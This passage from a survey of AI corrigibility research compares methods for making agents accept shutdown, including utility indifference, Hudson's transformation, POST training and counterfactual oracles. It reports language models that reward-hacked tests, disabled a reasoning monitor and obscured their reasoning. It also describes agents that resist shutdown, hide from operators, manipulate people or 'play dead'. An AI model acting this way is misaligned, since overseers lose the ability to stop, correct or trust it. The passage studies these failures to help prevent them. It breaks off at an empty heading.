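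Each maximum is the expected utility of the best action a under that function. If the agent can expect 10 from its task and 2 from suspending itself, θ is 8. When someone presses the switch, the agent suspends itself and gets 2 + 8 = 10, the same as it would have got by continuing its task.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes what this was meant to achieve. The agent should want to keep the switch, even if it can modify itself, and should not want to prevent or cause a press. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, discuss the proposal alongside five requirements for a corrigible agent:

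- It shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It doesn't prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
- Any agents it creates are corrigible too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The extra reward for shutting down, θ, depends on expectations that the agent may be able to change. If the agent can make itself believe, just before a shutdown, that its task would have been worth 100, θ rises to 98 and shutting down becomes worth 100. Hudson calls this a known problem with the proposal.

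The page *Utility indifference* on the forum LessWrong mentions an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein against this version and points to the minus sign in front of U_Y. Because of that sign, the payment grows when suspension looks bad. Suppose the agent could make suspension look worth −3 when the program calculates the payment. Then θ would be 13, and a suspension that turned out to be worth 2 would bring the agent 15 in total.

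An agent that is indifferent to shutdown also has no reason to use resources to keep the shutdown switch working, and the compensating reward does not make other agents that the agent builds accept shutdown.

### A stop that the agent may decline

Hudson's method covers every update, meaning any change people make to the agent's goal through a designated channel. Shutdown counts as an update that changes the agent's goal to shutting down at once. The designers choose the channels, which could include several stop buttons, a code phrase, or a switch that triggers when another channel fails. The agent may still resist changes made in other ways, for instance by an intruder.

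The first step is to make the agent myopic, with a discount factor of 0, and to reward each action with its action value Q under the original goal. This isn't enough, because Q already includes the effect of stops. If a stop would reduce the agent's reward, Q is higher for a route that disables the stop, so the myopic agent still takes that route.

Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse. Every action a comes in two versions: a₀ refuses any update that arrives during the action, and a₁ accepts it. Refusing costs nothing. Hudson's informal account, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The agent's reward is then

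R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ

Each action has two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them. Both earn Q, the value that the agent could expect if it refused updates, and the accepting version also earns a small bonus, δ. Q is calculated as if the agent will keep refusing in later steps, so it is the value of an idealized episode in which no update takes effect.

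Suppose a robot can go straight to its goal or first press a button that disables the stop. The values in this table are invented, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, a robot that can't refuse to be stopped gets 8 for pressing the button and 5 for taking the direct route, so it presses the button. If it can refuse, it takes the direct route and ignores the operator. After the transformation, the best choice is to take the direct route and accept being stopped. In real use, this choice is still worth only 5 by the original measure, because the robot no longer considers the off switch when it chooses a route.

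The bonus can be small because it only has to break a tie. The agent earns it for choosing to accept, whether or not anyone sends an update, so it can't earn more by provoking one. If the original goal would favour accepting, for instance because an update also makes the agent more capable, designers can use the larger of Q(s, a₀) and Q(s, a₁) in both rewards.

The agent can receive this reward after it chooses an action but before it carries it out, so the reward is already fixed by the time the agent could change its own beliefs or goal. This removes the incentive for self-deception that utility indifference created.

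### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates through the proper channels stopped working in some situations. An agent with such a goal never chooses an action because the action avoids an update. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation turns every "basic" goal into a corrigible one. Under one further condition, an agent with the transformed goal also pursues the original goal as successfully as the original agent would, up to the first update signal.

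A goal is basic if its reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. If an agent values keeping its present goal for its own sake, its goal isn't basic, although the transformation still removes its other reasons for resisting.

The further condition is that the environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, apart from some chance that the goal stays unchanged. Colleagues who help a robot more because they know it accepts shutdown would violate this. Hudson expects such violations to favour the corrigible agent.

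Hudson notes in a footnote that preventing an update must also reduce the agent's reward. If the button in the example were on the direct route, the robot would earn 10.1 whether or not it pressed the button. The definition of corrigibility allows the robot to press it, because pressing is among the best actions whether or not updates work. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channels lowers the agent's reward. The reduction must also be larger than the errors in the predicted values. If a detour to the button reduces the reward by 0.05 and the program overestimates the detour's value by 0.1, the robot will take the detour.

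When updates have no effect, no other corrigible goal does better as measured by the original goal. Hudson also proves that the transformed agent will let people override an action partway through, which matters when the action itself is dangerous.

An extension covers agents that the original agent creates, a case that Holtman left unsolved. The original agent can refuse updates for these helpers as well as for itself, and its reward is again calculated as if it refused them all. It therefore loses no reward by building helpers that accept updates, and building any other kind brings a penalty larger than any possible gain. Designers would have to recognize which actions create an agent, and Hudson's proof assumes that they already have a list of those actions.

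### Learning what a refusal is worth

In a large environment nobody knows Q exactly, so Hudson adds a critic to the agent's network to predict it, much like the one in Conrad and colleagues' drone. When nobody sends an update, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so ordinary episodes provide data on both. The network needs special data only for what happens after the agent refuses an actual request.

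Refusal therefore has to be a real option that the agent sometimes uses in training. Orseau and Armstrong's stop button had to fail occasionally for a similar reason, and Hudson conjectures that refusals, like those failures, could become rarer over time. Holtman's agent, by contrast, has to guess what would happen if it kept working after a press. If the button reliably forces a shutdown, an agent predicting what would follow a press that did nothing has to consider very unlikely explanations, such as the gods, aliens and simulations that *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* mentions.

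Refusal doesn't have to work every time. If it succeeds with probability p, taking the direct route and refusing is worth 10p + 5(1 − p), which is more than the 8 for pressing the button if p is above 0.6. But if pressing the button reduced the reward by only 0.1, p would have to be above 0.98. Hudson suggests that the prediction could also assume the refusal succeeds.

Training itself can give the agent something to resist, because adjusting the network during an episode changes the agent. Hudson's algorithm adjusts the network only after actions that accept updates, and stores the data from other steps until then.

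A commenter on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected that the agent would need many steps of experience refusing to be stopped before the predictions were accurate, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that starting from a pretrained model would shorten this phase, and that training any advanced agent involves the same difficulty. Hudson also notes that a predictor trained for accuracy may steer the agent toward actions with predictable results.

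The commenter also questioned Hudson's assumption that agents follow causal decision theory, choosing actions by what those actions will cause. Training adjusts a policy that applies at every step, and an agent might reason about that policy as a whole. It could then consider rewards at other steps, so a discount factor of 0 might not make it myopic. Hudson thinks training will tend to produce causal reasoning, but lists this assumption among the main limitations.

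### Two gridworlds

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch gridworld. On the way to its goal, the agent must cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile is a designated channel, and the agent can refuse that tile's signal. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one.

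The agents earned a reward of 32 for reaching the goal. Hudson compared the transformation, with a bonus of 8, to four other training methods and ran each 64 times. The table gives the percentage of runs when both tiles were active.

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary reward | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 |
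| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4 | 75.0 | 10.9 |
| Refusal impossible | 0 | 0 | 62.5 |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every signal, since the tile sends one only 90% of the time. When the designated tile was off from the start, they always reached the goal. In the last row, most of the agents that couldn't refuse disabled the tile, which supports Hudson's reason for allowing refusal.

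The comparison with the large reward is less informative. An agent that gets 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal should shut down, but three quarters of these agents refused. All the agents had first trained on 512 demonstration episodes in which the actions refused shutdown. Another 1,024 episodes were evidently too few for many of them to learn which choice earned more reward.

In the second experiment, the agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it triggers an update 90% of the time. If the agent accepts the update, a policy that picks only ripe fruit takes over. The agent should ignore the supervision when it chooses fruit and accept any update.

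On boards with plenty of fruit, agents with the ordinary reward accepted an update in 5% of test episodes, while transformed agents accepted one in 98%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid the fruit that would get them updated. They picked 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit per episode, compared with 7.82 for agents with the ordinary reward.

A reward of 64 for being updated worked almost as well as the transformation on these boards, with 96% acceptance. On boards with little fruit, acceptance fell to 74% with this reward but stayed at 95% with the transformation. The large reward also gave agents a reason to seek updates, and they often passed over ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit.

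### A test with prompts

For the 2026 revision, Hudson tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson described the transformed goal to the models in a prompt, without training them.

The models received 64 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass the tests only by cheating, or "reward hacking", for instance by exiting before the tests run. The prompt told the models to cheat. It also said that a monitor would read their reasoning, and that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. A fourth model served as the monitor.

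Two versions of the prompt set the goal of passing the tests without getting caught, and one of these also gave a command for disabling the monitor. The third version included the command but told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually doing so. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models.

| | Original goal | Original goal, can disable monitor | Transformed goal, can disable monitor |
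|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7 | 87.0 | 92.2 |
| Disabled the monitor | 0 | 73.4 | 1.0 |
| Tried to obscure their reasoning | 16.2 | 17.3 | 0.1 |

The models behind these averages differed widely. With the original goal, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 32.8% of tasks, partly because it often refused to cooperate. Kimi-K2.5 made nearly all the attempts to obscure reasoning. None of these attempts worked, and the monitor caught almost every case of cheating.

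With the transformed goal, the models still cheated but almost never resisted the monitor. This is the intended result, since the transformation makes an agent easier to stop without improving its goal. But the prompt included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor and dropped the one to avoid getting caught, so the models may simply have followed instructions. Testing a prompt that kept the original goal and only forbade disabling the monitor would have helped separate the two explanations. Hudson expects the transformation to have a more robust effect when applied in training, and leaves this to future experiments.

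### Ranking only episodes of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about how long an episode lasts. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent can prefer one ten-step episode to another, but has no preference between a ten-step episode and a twenty-step one. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

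In one gridworld, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down. If it first presses a button that delays the shutdown by one step, it can reach a coin worth 4. An agent that fully satisfies POST presses the button half the time and collects the best coin available in either case.

When the outcomes are uncertain, POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utility at each possible episode length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose leaving a switch alone has a utility of 3 in a short episode and 10 in a long one, and both lengths are equally likely. Disabling the switch lowers the utility by 1 in either case but makes the long episode 99% likely. An ordinary agent weights each utility by its probability, getting 6.5 for leaving the switch alone and 8.93 for disabling it, so it disables the switch.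 A neutral agent just adds the utilities, getting 3 + 10 = 13 for leaving the switch alone and 2 + 9 = 11 for disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone.

To train such agents, Cullen and colleagues use a reward function called DReST. The agent plays the same board many times, and on the ith run its reward for a coin is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most that the agent could collect in an episode of the length it chose. There are k possible lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long episode in its first two runs, choosing long again multiplies its reward by 0.9, and choosing short multiplies it by 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random.

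*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested this on a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 others. Neutrality, measured by the randomness of the choice between lengths, was 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. The share of available coins that the agents collected at their chosen length was also higher than for agents with an ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training boards, so the randomness may have prevented overfitting.

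The team's later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Unlike Hudson, the team trained the models. Qwen's probability of choosing the longer episode fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 afterwards.

The team then gave the models a different kind of problem, in which they could accept a lower score at every episode length to make a later shutdown more likely. Before training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with an average probability of 0.42. Training cut Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. The training carried over only partly to a situation the models hadn't practised, since a fully neutral agent would never accept the lower score. Llama also became less likely to influence its shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

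Hudson objects that ignoring probabilities gives very unlikely events too much influence. Suppose an episode almost always lasts an hour, but has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a year. Plan A is worth 5 if the episode lasts an hour and 0 if it lasts a year, while plan B is worth 4 and 2. A neutral agent chooses B, because its values add up to 6 rather than 5, and almost always ends up worse off. Designers could reduce the problem by measuring utility on a smaller scale for some lengths, and Cullen and colleagues note that the agent needn't treat all lengths as equally likely. But a fixed set of weights may not suit every situation. Hudson's agent instead uses the real probabilities of everything except its own updates.

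The measure of usefulness also doesn't count everything an agent gives up by satisfying POST. In the coin example, an agent that fully satisfies POST collects 3 on average, when it could collect 4 by always pressing the button. The team says that Neutrality+ should allow agents to be useful in the ordinary sense, but hasn't yet tested this. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the arguments that such solutions are needed rest on assumptions that still lack support.

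POST also doesn't guarantee that an agent will build only helpers that accept shutdown. In a comment on the post, the team replies that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't spend resources to build other helpers in secret.

### What Nayebi's theorem rules out

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements if the agent maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards. This seems to contradict Hudson, who claims to meet four of the requirements with the basic transformation and the fifth with the extension.

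Nayebi's result concerns environments with three features. An action called OFF shuts the agent down, after which it earns 0 forever. An action called REWIRE permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Catastrophic states give the agent a positive reward even though people consider them harmful.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, genuine rewards are at most 1, and the constant is 3. An agent that collects only genuine rewards can earn at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while REWIRE is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 and OFF is worth 0. The agent therefore avoids OFF if it expects to earn anything by continuing, and chooses REWIRE whenever it can. For the last part of the proof, Nayebi puts a large reward where the agent can reach it only through a catastrophic state, and the best policy passes through that state.

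| | Nayebi's impossibility result | Hudson's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Reward if the agent accepts a stop | 0 from then on | The predicted value of refusing, plus a bonus |
| Standard for later outcomes | The reward the agent actually receives, even after tampering | The original goal |
| Harmful states | The agent must not be drawn to them | No guarantee |

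With a discount factor of 0, the rewards from REWIRE arrive too late to count. But Hudson's agent also depends on a prediction of later rewards. If the predictor has learned the original goal, it gives REWIRE no special value. If it has learned from data that include tampered rewards, it may predict 30 for REWIRE, and the transformed agent would then choose it. Hudson acknowledges that the problem could move into the predictor in this way, and suggests training with several goals and judging each prediction by the goal the agent had when the prediction was made.

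The transformation doesn't help the agent avoid the catastrophic states. If the best route under the original goal passes through one, so does the best route under the transformed goal, although people can stop the agent on the way if they notice in time.

Nayebi's own solution uses five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that the agent can't make up for a failure to defer by doing better on the others. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score is between −1 and 1. Waiting for a person's approval instead of acting alone raises the first score from −1 to 1, which is worth 20 points. Waiting could lose the agent at most 19 points (12 on truthfulness, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task), so it always waits.

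This agent asks before every action, whereas Hudson's acts until someone tells it to stop. Nayebi's proof is exact for a single decision. Over many decisions, a large enough weight on deference ensures that the agent waits if the discount factor is below 0.5, an effective horizon of less than two steps. For agents that look further ahead, designers would also have to cap the rewards.

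## What goes wrong when an agent does not plan for interruption

An agent that loses nothing when someone stops it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to prepare. Suppose a robot can do a job in two ways. Plan A is worth 10 if the robot finishes and −20 if someone stops it midway. Plan B is slower, and is worth 9 if the robot finishes and 0 if someone stops it. If the probability of a stop is q, the average values are

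A: 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

B: 9(1 − q) = 9 − 9q

Plan B is better once q exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. But the idealized episode contains no stop, so plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 9 whatever q is. With q at 0.2, the figures are:

| Plan | Idealized score | Value in real use | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

The robot picks plan A, and its owner loses an average of 3.2 per job.

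The robot's data may well include the loss of 20. Q-learning can learn that halting midway is worth −20, but it ignores forced moves, so the loss never lowers the value of starting plan A. In Riedl and Harrison's virtual world, the robot would finish the job after the stop and collect its 10. Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for utility indifference, the scheme that compensates an agent for shutting down, where the agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press the button until someone does.

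### Work that is dangerous to leave half done

The −20 might stand for a load left hanging from a crane. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI system should do if it receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started before shutting off would require parts of the system to keep running for hours or days.

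Other industries have long had this problem. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that anyone can usually stop an escalator safely by pressing a button, but abruptly stopping a process plant can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state.

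In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, an interruption policy chooses the robot's actions during a stop, and designers can build a shutdown sequence into it. The policy could lower the crane's load before cutting the motors. But it has to start from wherever the robot is, and the robot got there without planning for stops. Halfway through plan A, there may be no quick and safe way to halt. Benavoli and colleagues, whom Perez cites, would give stop commands absolute priority over every other objective. They concede that this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state.

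### Stops on a schedule

Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case where an operator stops the agent for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, or announces a stop in advance. They want the agent to accept the stop and arrange its work to minimize the harm it does, which they say may require a completely different solution.

Suppose that at 1:30 a.m. the robot must choose between two one-hour jobs with the same values as plan A and plan B. A stop is now certain, so plan A will lose 20 and plan B will lose nothing. A safely interruptible robot still starts plan A every night, because it has learned the best policy for a world without stops. Giving it a clock doesn't help, because the time doesn't affect the values it learns.

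The designers could instead make the nightly stop part of the task, as Pardo and colleagues did with their hopper's time limit, so that the robot learns to plan for it. This is harmless if the robot can't influence the schedule. But if it can, and it expects to lose 20 at 2 a.m., it gains by setting the clock back or persuading the night operator to wait. The designers then have to prevent the robot from influencing the schedule.

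Existing rules give little guidance on interruptions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, and when operation may resume.

### Returning to the edge

An agent that doesn't plan for stops can also keep returning to a place where an operator always steps in. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short path along the edge of a loading dock, worth 10, or a longer path, worth 9. The robot would almost never fall from the short path, but the operator won't take the risk and stops it at the edge every time, so it delivers nothing. Its idealized score for the short path stays close to 10 however often the operator stops it, so it tries that path again on the next trip. Q-learning kept returning to a blocked action in the same way in Langlois and Everitt's simulation experiment.

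An agent that learns from what really happens can make the opposite mistake and learn to depend on being rescued. Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward of 10 for taking a bend fast and 8 for taking it slowly. One time in ten, the fast car would leave the road, for a reward of −100. If a safety driver always corrects the steering and the car still gets the 10, it learns to drive fast. Without the safety driver, the expected reward for driving fast is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

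Langlois and Everitt warn that a policy should not learn to rely on a supervisor who steps in during training but not in deployment. For the car, the idealized score gives the right answer if the designers know what happens when nobody corrects the steering. The robot at the dock has the opposite problem, because its operator will still be there after training.

### A switch that nobody maintains

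An agent that is indifferent to being stopped won't put any effort into making stops possible. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. With a little extra work, it could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but it has no reason to.

Suppose this work lowers the value of the project from 10 to 9.99, while machines that ignored the button would do damage worth −1,000 after a shutdown. With the payment that utility indifference adds to the shutdown score, the two options compare as follows:

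| | Project score | Shutdown score | Payment | Total after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that halt | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines that don't halt | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The compensation also covers the damage, so the agent prefers the machines that don't halt. Soares and colleagues prove that it would prefer them no matter how small the saving or how large the damage.

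The same reasoning applies to anything else that matters only during a stop. The agent won't repair a broken off switch if the repair takes time away from its task. It also won't tell the operator about a fault that calls for a shutdown. It gains nothing by hiding the fault, but reporting it would take a moment away from the task.

People can maintain the switch themselves. Perez recommends external controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but these are often missing. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but didn't happen, those involving physical harm or autonomous systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system.

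### Three requirements for a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what an agent would have to do beyond not resisting. In their model, H = 0 means that a person requests a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system and all its helpers have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the person, with 0 as a neutral level. They define three requirements:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone requested a shutdown, the system and its helpers would certainly shut down. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, so the requirement also covers requests that people would never make in practice.
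- Vigilance: if E[U] < E[U with S = 0], given what the person knows, then H = 0. The person requests a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them, on average, than stopping. The agent must ensure that this is the case.
- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting down does no harm on average.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an average value of at least 0 to the person. If stopping is better than continuing, the person asks the agent to stop and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and a cautious agent keeps the value of stopping at 0 or above.

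Plan A violates caution, because stopping the robot halfway through is worth −20. It also shows why obedience and vigilance aren't enough. Finishing from that point is worth 10, so even a well-informed operator will let the robot finish. An agent can therefore avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Obedience to stop requests is the easiest requirement for an idealized score to meet. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the interruption policy takes over, and Hudson's method gives the agent a bonus for accepting a stop. Utility indifference gives a weaker guarantee, because the agent obeys any request that arrives, but only if it hasn't already built helpers that nobody can stop.

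An idealized score does less to keep the operator vigilant, because it removes one reason to deceive them but the agent may have others. In an example from Carey and Everitt, manipulating a person brings the agent a reward of its own. An agent with utility indifference manipulates the person and then obeys every request. But the person sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they would have wanted, and the average outcome is −1/4, which is worse for them than a shutdown.

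The idealized score does not encourage caution. Hudson says that designers can address vigilance and caution through the original goal, but a penalty that applies only when the robot is stopped would not work for caution. The transformed reward is the value of refusing every stop, so if the original goal subtracts 20 when a stop leaves a job unfinished, the subtraction never enters the calculation. The original goal would have to penalize the dangerous condition itself, such as a hanging load, whether or not anyone stops the robot.

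Even an agent that obeys shutdown commands depends on a sound definition of shutdown. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) use a simpler standard, under which an agent is safe if it eventually reaches a state it can't leave. They acknowledge that such an agent could resist shutdown for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down. They also describe "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that the agent can leave it. A tiny change to the environment can create such a state and turn a safe agent into one that never shuts down.

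### Paying for a good shutdown

One remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up something to avoid a stop if this reward is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

Suppose a task is worth 10 and the agent has a 20% chance of being shut down before finishing it. The agent can hide from the operator, which cuts the chance to 10%, or make a nuisance of itself, which raises it to 30%. Either action lowers the task's value to 9.5. Hiding is worthwhile if the reward for being shut down is less than 5.5, and being a nuisance is worthwhile if that reward is more than 13.5. If either action lowers the task's value only to 9.95, these limits become 9.55 and 10.35. The more easily an agent can influence people, the more closely the shutdown reward has to match the task's value. The reward must also change when that value changes,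 for instance if the agent wins the lottery.

Setting the reward for shutdown too high can be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm so that people press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this proposal can overcome the manipulation problem and would provide trip wires for detecting dangerous capabilities.

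### Fixing the chance of a stop

Designers can avoid this tradeoff by penalizing the agent for the risk in each plan, whether or not a stop occurs. They estimate q, the probability of a stop, once and subtract q times the difference in value between finishing and being stopped. With q at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 30 = 6 for plan A and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for plan B. The scores become 4 and 7.2, the same as the values in real use, and the robot picks plan B. Because q is fixed, the robot can't lower the penalty by hiding from the operator. But if the training program keeps re-estimating q from the robot's own record, hiding lowers future penalties, and the robot again has an incentive to hide.

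Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, applies the same idea more generally. As Carey and Everitt present it, the agent maximizes

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

R_N is the reward when nobody requests a shutdown, and R_S is the reward when someone does. Designers can give the two terms different weights, but the agent's actions can't change those weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the robot can lock the operator out, which reduces its reward by 1. An ordinary agent would lock the door and carry out plan A for a reward of 9, which is more than the 7.2 from plan B. With fixed weights, locking the door only subtracts 1 from the reward for either plan.

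A causally indifferent agent also prepares for a shutdown, because it has to do well in the case where someone requests one. It therefore avoids building helpers that nobody can stop. But it has no particular reason to keep people informed. In the example with the manipulated person, it behaves just like the agent with utility indifference.

The "do" in the formula prevents a problem that Soares and colleagues found with utility indifference. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. If its score is the average over cases where the button isn't pressed, building the arm raises the score from 5 to 10, because only the heads cases remain. With the "do", the score is the average over both heads and tails, calculated as if the button were not pressed, so it stays at 5.

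Deleting interrupted trips from the warehouse log means averaging only over trips where nobody pressed the stop button. This rewards a robot for getting itself stopped whenever a trip is going badly, because that trip is then left out of the average. Holtman's planning agent avoids this because the arm can't change the odds of a press in the agent's planning world.

### Counting some interruptions as part of the task

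Designers can also let the agent learn from some interruptions and not others. Langlois and Everitt suggest doing this by choosing which action to record, as with the operator's stops and the whisky in their gridworlds. Suppose half of the robot's stops come from flat batteries and half from the operator. If the robot learns only from the battery stops, q is 0.1 in its data, so plan A is worth 7 and plan B is worth 8.1. The robot picks plan B, even though it still doesn't account for the operator's stops.

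The agent will now try to avoid interruptions that count as part of the task. This is fine for flat batteries if the robot can avoid them only by recharging in time, but it is less safe for maintenance stops if the robot can postpone them by hiding signs of wear. So before designers count an interruption as part of the task, they need to check every way the agent could avoid it.

### Separate penalties

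A third remedy is to penalize the agent for breaking the off switch, misleading the operator or building helpers that nobody can stop. Hudson points out that in a small gridworld, designers could penalize both refusing a stop and pressing the button that disables it. In a richer environment, they can't list every way of preventing a stop, and the agent may find one they missed.

Soares and colleagues object that a penalty for deception leaves the agent with a reason to deceive, so the agent would search for ways to influence people without meeting the penalty's definition of deception. They compare adding the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread.

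This objection is weaker if the agent already has an idealized score, because it then gains nothing by preventing a stop. The penalty only has to exceed the score the agent loses by maintaining the switch. If maintenance lowers the score by 0.01, a penalty of 1 for a broken switch is enough, unless the agent can fool the sensor that checks the switch and lose less than 0.01 by doing so. The penalty must apply whenever the switch is broken. If it applied only when someone pressed the button and nothing happened, an ordinary agent would have a reason to keep people from pressing it, and utility indifference would cancel the penalty. If the penalty is too large, the agent might spend its time checking the switch again and again.

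Carey and Everitt propose making obedience, vigilance and caution strict constraints and letting the agent maximize its reward within them. This guarantees all three if any policy can meet them. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person, and designers who could specify that would have little need for a stop button. They therefore mention substitutes, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or having AI advisers debate them. For caution, they suggest penalizing large or irreversible side effects. This could steer the robot away from plan A without anyone estimating q, if the damage from a half-finished job is hard to reverse and the penalty applies as soon as the robot creates the danger.

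## Oracles scored only on answers that nobody reads

The methods so far fill in the part of an episode that is lost when the episode is stopped early. An oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, needs a different idealized episode because it may be able to raise its score by influencing the people who read its answers.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume a worst case. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the largest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward would give that answer to any question. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, but it would also remove the oracle's reason to answer well.

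### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle, which works in four steps:

1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. The probability is small.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
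4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until F is known, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which is a formula whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². With this rule, the oracle's expected reward is

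−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²]

Var(F | E) and E(F | E) are the variance and expected value of F after an erasure. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so neither depends on o. The oracle can influence only the last term, which is zero when o = E(F | E). Its best answer is therefore the outcome it would expect if nobody read the answer.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example of a self-confirming prediction has a 2% chance of failing, but a 99.9% chance if a trusted oracle announces that the bank is certain to fail. F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

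| Forecast | Average squared error if people read it | Average squared error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.98 |

An oracle scored on what happens after people read its forecast gets its best score by causing the bank run, whereas a counterfactual oracle gets its best score by answering 2%. A message that persuades readers to release the oracle scores no better than the false alarm, because it earns 0 if people read it, like every other answer, and scores badly as a forecast if they don't. This reasoning assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer and maximizes only its score on the current question. Designers could apply the same idea to Holtman's planning agent by giving it a planning world without readers.

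The reward can also be the sum of the scores for several questions, in which case one erasure hides all the answers. With a suitable scoring rule, the oracle can name the most likely outcome and state its probability.

### An experiment with 26 companies

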